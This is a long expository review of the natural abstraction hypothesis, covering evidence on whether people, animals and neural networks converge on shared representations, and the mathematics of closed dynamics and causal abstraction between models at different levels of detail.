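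Stakenborg's broadest argument is that physical theories often don't blend smoothly into one another. For example, the theory of light waves should turn into the simpler theory of rays as the wavelength shrinks towards zero, but the transition isn't smooth at caustics, such as the bright curve at the bottom of a cup in sunlight. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness there, and explaining the fine fringes that actually appear requires ideas from both theories. Stakenborg concludes that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each suited to a certain scale and describing its own kinds of things. If so, a mind that learned about the world at one scale might never arrive at the concepts appropriate to another.

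If this is right, no single vocabulary describes the whole of nature, but the hypothesis doesn't need one. Emmy and her neighbour both deal with apples at the scale of apples, and can share that concept whether or not it connects neatly to quantum theory. Stakenborg accepts that strong convergence may hold across many of the scales that matter to people, but attributes the convergence seen so far to shared human data, instruments and interests, and to similar learning methods. One reader, who had trained networks on texts and on gene activity, replied that this explanation understates how much the order of events in the world constrains what a system can learn.

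### Three readings of "natural"

Abstractions depend partly on what information the observer can use, so "natural" can't mean that the world alone determines them. In 2025 Wentworth came close to saying that it does, in a passage about the gas that Stakenborg quotes. He wrote that energy, particle count and volume summarise all the information that "can actually be used" to predict the gas a short time later, whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. But a being with unlimited precision and computing power could use far more information, and the physicist who can separate the isotopes can use a little more. Unless we assume some limits on observers, Soto's counting argument implies that no abstraction is better than any other.

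At the other extreme, each observer's make-up might determine its abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* is close to this view, attributing convergence on the same abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the systems. But choosing an abstraction doesn't make it useful. One reader borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the point in America with half the population on either side of it. Anyone can define this point, but hardly anything depends on it. Very different observers also sometimes arrive at the same abstraction. Bosch and colleagues note that echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, yet all can reveal a solid obstacle.

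The defensible reading is that the world and a class of observers together determine which abstractions are natural. One definition of macrostates from physics has this form. It defines them as the most detailed grouping of states that uses only distinctions the observer can make and whose future depends only on its present. The first condition depends on the observer and the second on the system.

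The objections also help define the class of minds the hypothesis covers. Its members must have senses of limited precision, inputs from local parts of the world, limited computing power, and needs varied enough that they do worse without useful abstractions. Many possible minds meet these conditions, so the hypothesis isn't trivial on this reading, and it could turn out to be false.

Bosch and colleagues could accept this reading. They think different observers share representations because the constraints on them overlap, and that any universal representations come from constraints all observers share. They disagree with Wentworth about what happens as minds become more capable. He expects general minds to be able to learn one another's abstractions, whereas they expect lasting differences because each mind is adapted to its own way of life. Emmy and her neighbour have the same kind of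 body and many of the same needs, so on either view she can expect to share most of the neighbour's everyday concepts, but she should be less confident that she shares a bee's.

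## Do people, animals and neural networks converge on the same abstractions?

Wentworth disagrees with Bosch and colleagues about minds that researchers can examine, so evidence should eventually show who is right. Comparisons between people are the easiest to make but the weakest test of the hypothesis, because people have similar brains, bodies and surroundings.

### People and monkeys

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied word learning by showing adults and young children one or more objects with a made-up word, then asking which other objects the word applied to. People who had seen one Dalmatian often extended the word to other dogs, while people who had seen three Dalmatians mostly kept it for Dalmatians. This inference is sensible because if the word meant "dog" and one dog in a hundred were a Dalmatian, three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only one time in a million. But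 it works only for a learner choosing from a short list of meanings, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". The result supports discreteness, at least among people. It doesn't show where the list comes from, since the participants already spoke a language with words for all three.

Colour is a harder test because wavelength varies smoothly, with no obvious places to divide it. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages, most unwritten, named 330 coloured chips and picked the best examples of each colour word. In most languages, the best examples cluster around similar shades, close to what English speakers call red, yellow, green and blue. The boundaries between colours vary much more. Many languages have one word for green and blue, and Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. This resembles how Wentworth expects clustering algorithms to agree about clumps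 but disagree about where they end. However, the colour clumps may come more from the human eye, which has three kinds of colour receptor, than from the world.

Comparing species is a better test of whether minds draw on a shared pool of information. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) showed the same 92 images to people and monkeys, and recorded activity in a part of the brain that recognises objects. For each species, they calculated how much the responses differed between every pair of images, then compared the two tables of differences. They used this method because they had scanned the people but used electrodes on the monkeys, so they couldn't match the recordings cell by cell. The tables were similar, and in both species the main division was between animate and inanimate things. Monkeys are close relatives of ours with similar eyes, so the result is only weak evidence about more distant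 species such as bees. But the method applies to any two systems that respond to the same things, and researchers now use versions of it on neural networks.

### Early comparisons of networks

Two networks can store the same information in different neurons, so their neurons usually can't be matched in a simple way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways around this. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image-recognition network to the last layers of another, training a simple layer in between to translate. The combined network still performed well even when one of the originals had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. This supports the idea that different networks represent some of the same information. However, the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones,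 and early layers mostly detect things like edges, which are far simpler than the concept of a tree.

Dravid and colleagues (2023) found single neurons, which they called "Rosetta Neurons", that respond to the same visual patterns across a range of networks. These are good evidence for discreteness, because we wouldn't expect matching neurons if networks used arbitrary mixtures of features. But Li and colleagues, in one of the first studies of this kind, had found that networks also have features that other networks lack.

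Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on the task of combining elements of mathematical groups, which has exact answers. For example, one rotation of a square followed by another is always equivalent to a single rotation. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

Adding days of the week is a simple task of this type. The days form a cycle of seven, so three days after Friday is Monday. A network can place the days around a circle in their usual order, each a seventh of a turn after the last, and add days by adding angles. The same method works if each day is two sevenths or three sevenths of a turn after the last. All three arrangements contain the same information, because the angle determines the day in each. But Monday's neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday in the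 first arrangement and Thursday and Friday in the second. The possible arrangements form a discrete set, as Wentworth would expect, but chance can still determine which one a network uses.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and larger, more capable networks recover more of the reality that produces them.

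Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each item i, the researchers found the k images that the vision network placed nearest to it and the k captions that the language model placed nearest to it, then counted the items on both lists:

sᵢ = |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

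The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of sᵢ over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) for n items, which is roughly 0.01 here, since Huh and colleagues used k = 10.

The score measures how much networks agree about which things are alike, so it can be low for networks that contain the same information. With two neighbours per day, the first two arrangements of the week score 0, below the average of 0.33 for random arrangements, even though each can be worked out from the other.

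Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks in a standard set of tests were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision networks. Both results support a shared pool of abstractions and suggest that capable networks use more of it. However, the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

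They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the value is the base-2 logarithm of 50, about 5.6 bits. One common training method rewards a network for distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the network's similarities approach these values, up to a constant. If every event has exactly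 one image and exactly one caption, the values are the same for images as for captions, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions agree.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation strictly holds only if an observation preserves all the information about an event. The derivation is therefore a poor model of abstraction, which discards nearly all of that information.

Their study of colour bears on human-compatibility. Networks trained on text arrange colour words in roughly the way people perceive the colours, and so does a representation based on which colours occur together in photographs. The match is striking, but neither source is independent of people. Sighted people wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue because those suit human eyes.

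### Does the convergence survive better measurement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can seem more alike without being so. First, some similarity measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and this false similarity grows as the networks' width (the number of values a network uses to describe each item) increases relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 comparisons, while two of 40 layers give 1,600.

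Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image had a random partner, and repeating the whole calculation many times. Let τ be a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. A real score s above τ becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything lower becomes zero. If shuffled captions often reached 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 would fall to 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each measure tracked the language model's ability:

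| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) | Overall arrangement of all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, the evidence that the overall arrangements converge largely disappeared. The networks still agreed increasingly about which items are close to one another, but not about how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A later paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), reports a sharper effect of calibration in one family of language models, LLaMA-1, where a trend of 0.68 became −0.85. It proposes describing what two models share by the full set of similarity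 criteria they meet, rather than by any single measure.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the surviving result. With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two networks can agree simply because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues kept the original queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Agreement between networks that handle the same kind of data stayed stable with the same enlargement, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. Even 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level, but beating chance is a very low standard for the claim that networks are converging on one representation.

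In an example from Koepke and colleagues, a vision network and a language model each look for the closest match to a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable. When the researchers counted the nearest hundredth of the collection instead of a fixed number of items, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues found agreement about neighbours because of these broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%.

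This counts against the Platonic hypothesis more than against Wentworth's. He expects minds to share summaries such as "car", and a language model can't learn about the pose from a caption that doesn't mention it. The pattern also fits his reply about clumps, since the networks agree about the groups but disagree about what lies inside them. But broad categories are the easiest to agree on, especially when people chose the photographs and wrote the captions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model. If the test items fall into obvious groups, almost any competent network will find them.

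Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models, and found that agreement with vision models stopped rising as the language models improved. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised the scores, but Koepke and colleagues found that neither better models nor richer captions produced agreement about fine detail. This supports Bosch and colleagues' view that greater capability won't remove differences in how minds represent the world, but only weakly, because the language and vision models never receive the same information. A fairer test of Wentworth's view would be to give a capable system the missing information and measure how quickly it learned the other system's distinctions.

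### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks organise the world in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without examples of matching items, much as an astronomer could line up two unlabelled maps of the same stars by the shapes the stars form. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) reports that Jha and colleagues (2025) did this with the internal representations of different models. They trained a translator to recover the original representation after translating it into the other model's terms and back.

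This is better evidence for convergence than a similarity score, because it requires the two representations to have the same distinctive shape. The method would fail on the days of the week, arranged as seven equally spaced points on a circle, because that arrangement can be rotated or reflected onto itself in fourteen ways. The result is also relevant to Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encryption, because somebody found a practical translation between the representations.

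Koepke and colleagues doubt that such results extend very far. They say such work uses restricted settings, and note that one method for matching images to text without paired examples was tested on collections with only a hundred categories. The models Jha and colleagues translated between had also all learned from human-written text, so a common shape could come from language rather than from the things it describes.

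### Shared data and shared designs

Almost every comparison of networks has this problem, because people decide what to photograph, usually place it near the middle of the picture, and describe it with words they already share. Networks trained on these pictures and descriptions may be copying human concepts. Huh and colleagues found that vision networks trained on images with captions agree better with language models than other vision networks do, so human descriptions do increase convergence. They add that researchers often set out to build systems that work like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Both would make networks more alike regardless of what the world is like.

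Comparisons with brains have the same problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that language models should match brain activity better if they are larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on both images and text. But a language model learns from sentences that human brains produced, so it could come to resemble a brain by imitating its output. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of training data strongly affected how well networks matched brains.

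Rusnak found that several vision networks agree more with one another about photographs that people rated beautiful than about ones they rated ugly. One of these networks had learned from images alone, without captions. Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis. But the networks might also agree more because admired photographs tend to show one clear subject in a conventional way, and because the training data contained many pictures like them. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing beautiful and ugly photographs that are equally clear and equally common.

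DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet researchers have found human chess concepts inside it. It can't have copied them from human games, because it never saw any. This is a rare case where people and a network didn't learn from shared examples, and it is among the best evidence that they arrive at the same abstractions independently. But people and AlphaZero play on the same board by the same rules, with the pieces already separated into discrete units, while the physical world isn't divided up so neatly.

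Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape, while standard networks mostly named the texture. Networks can therefore match people on ordinary photographs while using different variables, which counts against the claim that both use natural abstractions. The December 2021 summary of the hypothesis on which Wentworth commented attributes the difference partly to people having evolved with moving scenes, where shape matters more. Wentworth added that these networks apply the same small detectors all over an image, which favours repeating patterns. Both explanations are plausible, and Geirhos and colleagues did get networks to rely more on shape by training them on images with misleading textures. But if design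 and training data can make a network differ from people, they could also make other networks converge.

### The same information, used differently

Even if two minds carried exactly the same information, they might not work in the same way. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. Joining half of one network to half of another is therefore a weaker test than it seems. The combined network may perform well because the translating layer extracts information that the second half can use, even if the first half doesn't use it in the same way.

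A translator's success means less when the translator is more flexible. If researchers allow translators of any complexity, they can match a language model with random weights to an algorithm the model cannot carry out. This is a good reason to prefer simple translators, such as rotations, and to also test them on untrained networks.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this objection. Suppose two networks each have a group of neurons that respond to photographs of cows. One group may be detecting cows, and the other cows or green fields. As long as every cow in the data stands in a field, both groups respond to the same pictures. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the responses alone don't show whether a representation means "cow" or "cow or field". The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.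 For instance, a researcher could show both networks a cow on a beach, or change the neurons' activity and see what each network does.

Wentworth's claim is about internal structure, so it needs evidence of this second kind. Most of the large studies measure only which items a network treats as similar. They provide evidence about what information minds share, but much less about whether minds divide that information into the same variables.

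### Tests of redundancy

Hardly anyone has tested the redundant information hypothesis itself. Wentworth tried some ideas on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one trial, a few images that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he had predicted hardly mattered. He described another set of checks on such networks as being about information at a distance rather than redundancy.

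He had more success with networks that generate images. Such a network turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Wentworth calculated how every pixel responds to a slight change in each number, then used singular value decomposition to find the combinations of changes that affect the picture most. He did this for two networks trained on the same data, using codes that made them produce nearly the same picture. The ways that picture could vary were roughly the same in both networks. He also found that separate patches within a picture depended strongly on the same few combinations, and otherwise each depended on different ones.

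The second result looks like a natural latent. The few shared combinations affect every patch, so each patch carries information about them, and once they are fixed, the patches vary more or less independently. But Wentworth called the work "rough heuristic testing" and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. A network of this type also computes every patch from one code, so some sharing between patches is built in. And two networks trained to imitate the same pictures should agree about how those pictures vary, even if the networks work differently inside.

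A random subset of the neurons in a layer can be nearly as useful for a new task as the whole layer. This shows that networks store information redundantly, but not that the information was redundant in the world.

Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest a more direct test on MNIST in *Appendix Natural Abstractions*, a companion to their review. A researcher would train a program to find the smallest latent that makes the pixels independent of one another, then check whether that latent identifies the digit and the handwriting style. If the images were all sixes, the latent should identify only the style. The researcher would then resample the pixels one at a time, each given all the others, and check whether the same information survives. Success would support discreteness and human-compatibility as well as the redundancy account.

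Chan, Lang and Jenner list several difficulties. Each of an image's 784 pixels adds a term to the calculation. A program that has learned the distribution of digits will also give high probability to some images that look nothing like digits. The latent might contain the right information in a form nobody can read. The choice of parts is also a problem, because the lower halves of a 1, a 4, a 7 and a 9 can all be a single upright stroke, so half an image doesn't always reveal the digit. The digit could then fail the strict test of redundancy, even though it is the most natural summary of the image for people who can read.

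### An experiment to separate natural latents from shared data

A simulated world would let researchers control both the latents and the data. Suppose there are two such worlds, each with two sensors that show a position from 1 to 8. In both worlds, the first sensor shows every position equally often. In the block world, the positions form two blocks, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, and the second sensor shows any of the four positions in the same block as the first sensor's position. In the ring world, the positions form a circle, and the second sensor shows either the same position as the first or one of the next three clockwise.

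In both worlds, the first reading narrows the second from eight possibilities to four, so the sensors share exactly one bit of information. The block is an exact natural latent in the block world, but the ring world has none, because only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each sensor alone.

The researchers would train many networks to predict the second reading from the first through a one-bit channel. In the block world, the best message is the block, so every successful network should send it. In the ring world, the best message is which half of the ring the first reading is in, and a ring of eight positions can be halved in four equally good ways. Two networks share one bit if they cut the ring in the same place, 0.19 bits if their cuts are one position apart, and nothing if their cuts are two apart. The average is 0.34 bits if they choose their cuts at random.

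Some networks would also have to predict captions, which play the part of human culture. In the block world the captions name the block, and in the ring world they always use the same cut. The expected agreement between two networks is then:

| World | Sensor readings only | Readings and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks (natural latent) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ring (no natural latent) | 0.34 bits | 1 bit |

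With captions, the networks agree perfectly in both worlds, so their agreement is not evidence for or against natural latents. Most studies of vision and language models have the same problem. Without captions, the difference in agreement between the two worlds shows how much convergence is due to the natural latent. If networks in the block world failed to agree, that would be evidence against Wentworth and Lorell's argument that limited minds will tend to use natural latents.

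The design of the networks could still mislead the researchers. A network that receives the positions as the numbers 1 to 8 may always cut the ring between 8 and 1, because the numbers jump there. The researchers should give each network its own random labels for the positions and use several architectures. They should also vary the width of the channel to find out how narrow it must be for the networks to converge. A three-bit channel can carry the exact position, so a network that has one doesn't need an abstraction.

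A real-world version would need data that people had not already sorted. One network could learn from satellite radar and another from underwater microphones in the same stretch of sea, with no labels or captions. Researchers could look in each network for a variable that tracks individual ships, then change that variable to see whether the network's predictions change accordingly. People would still have chosen the instruments and where to put them, so the experiment would reduce the influence of shared human choices but not remove it.

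## How can models at different levels of detail be made to agree?

Many minds could share a high-level variable that is useless for predicting what happens next. Everyone has the concept "the neighbour is at home", for example, but predicting when the neighbour will come out might require knowing which room they are in. Emmy needs a high-level model that agrees with a detailed one about what will happen and what would happen if somebody intervened.

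### Predicting from a summary

A cat divides its time between a kitchen, a bedroom, a garden and a street. Where it goes in the next hour depends only on where it is now, so its movements form a Markov chain:

| From | To kitchen | To bedroom | To garden | To street | Total indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bedroom | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
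| Street | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The cat's owner only wants to know whether it is indoors. If the cat is in either room, the probability that it will be indoors an hour later is 0.8. If it is in either outdoor place, the probability is 0.4. The owner can therefore replace the four places with two states, "indoors" and "outdoors", without losing any information about whether the cat will be indoors.

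Mathematicians call a chain lumpable for a given grouping if, for any groups A and B, every state i in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

Σ p(i → j), summed over the states j in B, is the same for every i in A

A variable has closed dynamics if you can predict its future from its present value without further low-level detail. "Indoors or outdoors" has closed dynamics here because the chain is lumpable.

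If the owner widens the bedroom window, the second row becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. A cat in the bedroom now has only a 0.6 chance of being indoors an hour later, while a cat in the kitchen still has a 0.8 chance. The chance therefore also depends on how the cat came in. A cat that has just come from the street must be in the kitchen, so its chance is 0.8. A cat that has just come from the garden is in the bedroom three times out of four, so its chance is 0.65. The two-state model cannot represent these differences.

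In the long run, knowing whether the cat is indoors gives the owner 0.065 bits of information about whether it will be indoors an hour later, while knowing exactly where it is gives 0.084 bits. The two-state model therefore loses a little under a quarter of the useful information. The owner might keep it if that loss is acceptable, but would otherwise have to track the rooms separately.

### Closed variables need not last

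With the original window, the owner's two-state model is exactly right, but the cat's present state soon stops mattering. The probability that the cat is indoors after n hours is

- 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4ⁿ if it is indoors now
- 2/3 − 2/3 × 0.4ⁿ if it is outdoors now

The gap between these forecasts shrinks to 40% of its previous size every hour. After five hours, they are 67% and 66%. The present state provides 0.11 bits of information about the state one hour later, but only 0.00008 bits about the state five hours later.

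So "indoors or outdoors" is not a natural latent between the cat's position now and its position much later, because the later position gives almost no information about whether the cat is indoors now. No other fact about its present position lasts either, so over long periods the only natural latent is a constant. A search for information that lasts would therefore miss "indoors or outdoors", the one summary the owner needs.

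A variable can also persist without having closed dynamics. A light bulb that works today will almost certainly work tomorrow, but when it fails depends on thin spots in the filament, which the variable "working" doesn't include. Persistence guarantees closed dynamics only when it is exact, and then trivially, since the best forecast for a quantity that never changes is its present value.

A model of an agent mainly needs variables whose dynamics are closed. Emmy's neighbour gets hungry, spends money and runs out of apples, and Emmy wants to predict these changes. The neighbour's beliefs must also change, or the neighbour could never learn. Lasting facts, such as the neighbour's liking for apples, are useful as fixed settings, but Emmy can't predict from them alone which day the neighbour will go shopping.

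### Fluids, gases and software

Physicists have long used summaries that change in a predictable way. They describe a fluid by its density, velocity and temperature at each point, which they call hydrodynamic variables. These track how the conserved quantities, mass, momentum and energy, are spread through the fluid. A warm patch of air can lose its extra energy only by passing it to the surrounding air, which takes far longer than the few collisions that scramble most other details about the molecules. A molecule in air typically goes a fraction of a billionth of a second between collisions, while a temperature difference across a centimetre of still air takes roughly a second to even out, and one across ten centimetres takes about a hundred times as long.

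Between these two timescales, the equations of fluid dynamics predict the hydrodynamic variables from their own present values, so their dynamics are approximately closed. Much later, only the totals for the whole container remain, which are the quantities the telephone theorem identifies in a box of gas. The equations fail where the fluid changes sharply over the distance a molecule travels between collisions, as in a strong shock wave. Even where they hold, small errors in the starting values can grow, so closed dynamics don't guarantee a good long-range weather forecast.

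*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler gas, the Ehrenfest model. A container has two chambers, and at each step one of n molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so the count has closed dynamics. The count is not conserved, however. With 40 molecules and q = 1, the expected count moves 5% closer to 20 at each step. Tracking only the count reduces the number of states from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 41.

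The count is closed because the molecules are interchangeable. Suppose half of them are heavy and move a tenth as readily as the rest. If the left chamber holds the 20 light molecules, the count has a 50% chance of falling at the next step, but if it holds the 20 heavy ones, the chance is 5%. Keeping separate counts of light and heavy molecules restores closed dynamics but requires 441 states instead of 41.

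Rosas and colleagues generalise from such cases to any process X with a high-level summary Z. Their first condition, information closure, is that the detailed past is no better than the summarised past for predicting the summary's future:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. The test groups the histories of Z, and separately the histories of X, by the forecasts they give for Z. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match one-to-one. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to the earlier condition. Despite the name, they grant that the result supports claims about interventions only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise it concerns only the best available predictions.

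They compare closed processes to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors that store them. One system can have several closed levels. In one of their examples, a walker wanders through a network of tightly linked communities. The community the walker is in has closed dynamics, and so does the size of that community, which is a further summary. In another example, simulations of refugees, the number of people in each place is closed under certain conditions. Those numbers can then be simulated exactly, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of places instead of the number of people. However, the simulated people in one place all follow the same rule, like the interchangeable molecules. If some were travelling to join their families and others were looking for work, a single count would not be enough.

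A summary can have closed dynamics and still not be useful. A constant is closed, and Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is too, because nothing at any level predicts it. They therefore also compare the computations that different levels carry out, which puts noise and constants in the same trivial class.

One of their conserved quantities shows that even a non-trivial closed summary may be of no use to a local observer. In a ring of cells that are each on or off, a cell is on at the next step exactly when an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Each cell affects three cells, an odd number, so the parity of the total number of "on" cells never changes. This parity is a closed summary, but if the cells start at random, an observer who sees all but one of them learns nothing about it. Closed dynamics therefore doesn't imply redundancy, and a theory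 of natural abstractions that aims to support prediction has to require both.

### Interventions on a summary

The owner with the widened window might collect months of records and find that a cat indoors has a 70% chance of being indoors an hour later. This average is correct, but she can't use it to predict what will happen if she carries the cat inside, because the chance is 80% if she puts it down in the kitchen and 60% in the bedroom. With the original window, the choice of room makes no difference.

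Rosas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lumpability. A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if a summary of its states has closed dynamics whatever the starting probabilities of the detailed states. It is weakly lumpable if this holds only for particular starting probabilities. Intervening usually changes those probabilities, so a summary of a weakly lumpable chain can pass every test of passive prediction and still fail when someone intervenes.

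Total cholesterol is a standard example of a summary on which it is unclear how to intervene. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. High LDL raises the risk of heart disease. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart disease, although doctors long believed that HDL lowers the risk, so we will assume that HDL has no effect. We will also assume that a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 180 if we ignore the other particles, that the patient's risk of heart disease is 10%, and that each unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk.

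If everyone in a population has the same HDL level, total cholesterol predicts the risk perfectly. But lowering the total by 20 has no definite effect, because taking 20 from LDL reduces the patient's risk to 8%, while taking 20 from HDL leaves it at 10%. One remedy is to replace the total with its two parts, as with the light and heavy molecules. Another is to allow only treatments that act on LDL alone.

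### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a general definition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern developed stricter versions in 2019. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model and H is the high-level model. The function τ summarises a low-level state, and ω translates a low-level intervention into a high-level one. Theorists picture the condition as a square with two routes between opposite corners. One route is to intervene in L, run it and summarise the result with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω and then run H under the translated intervention. The square commutes if both routes give the same result for every permitted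 intervention.

The two ways of lowering total cholesterol by 20 translate into the same high-level intervention, but the detailed model gives a risk of 8% for one and 10% for the other. No high-level model can match both, so the square can't commute. It does commute if only interventions on LDL are permitted. Whether a high-level model is correct therefore depends on the set of permitted interventions.

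Beckers and Halpern's stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to depend on its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small neural network that compares two pairs of things. The network must decide whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. Two of its units compute

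max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the members of the first pair. Both units are zero if the members are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two units together therefore correspond to the high-level variable "the first pair match". Two other units do the same for the second pair.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". A researcher can then give the first two units the values they would have if the first pair were 1, 0. The high-level algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes", because both pairs now count as different, and the network's answer does change. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

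In networks that learn from data, groups of units rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. In an earlier study, Geiger's group trained a network on this task and could not match groups of its units to the algorithm's variables. They found a match only after rotating the space of the network's internal activity, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of units. Geiger and colleagues call such a change of variables a translation, and count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply causal abstraction to groups of agents in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

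### Measuring the error

Real high-level models rarely make the square commute exactly, so researchers measure the distance between the two routes' answers. They can take the largest distance over all permitted interventions or the average over the interventions they expect, and the choice affects which high-level model is best. Suppose nine out of ten treatments lower LDL and the tenth lowers HDL. A model that predicts a risk of 8% after any of them is wrong by 0.2 percentage points on average and 2 points in the worst case, while one that predicts 9% is always wrong by 1 point. Emmy might choose the first for everyday planning and the second if a large mistake would be disastrous.

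Neural network researchers often use interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This is easy to compute, but it covers only the final answer and only the swaps they tested. A high score also means little unless the researchers restrict the translation.

### When every network contains every algorithm

Suppose a clock has eight positions and somebody makes a table pairing each position with one step of an eight-step calculation. They can follow the whole calculation by watching the clock, but only because the table already contains the steps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that a mapping between states is too weak a test of what a physical system computes. Causal abstraction seems to avoid the problem because it also requires the system to respond correctly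 to interventions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently complicated translation brings the problem back. Their theorem applies to any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
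- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, some reversible translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network for all interventions that swap in values from other inputs. The second and third assumptions suggest why. If a layer identifies the input, a powerful enough translation can compute the algorithm's variables from it, then select a pattern of activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting because it relies on perfect information about the network.

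Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. The researchers tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Bob were in the shop, and Bob gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order Ann, Bob, Bob or Ann, Bob, Ann. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the researchers matched the algorithm to models of every size by using a complicated translation, even before training, when the weights were random. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

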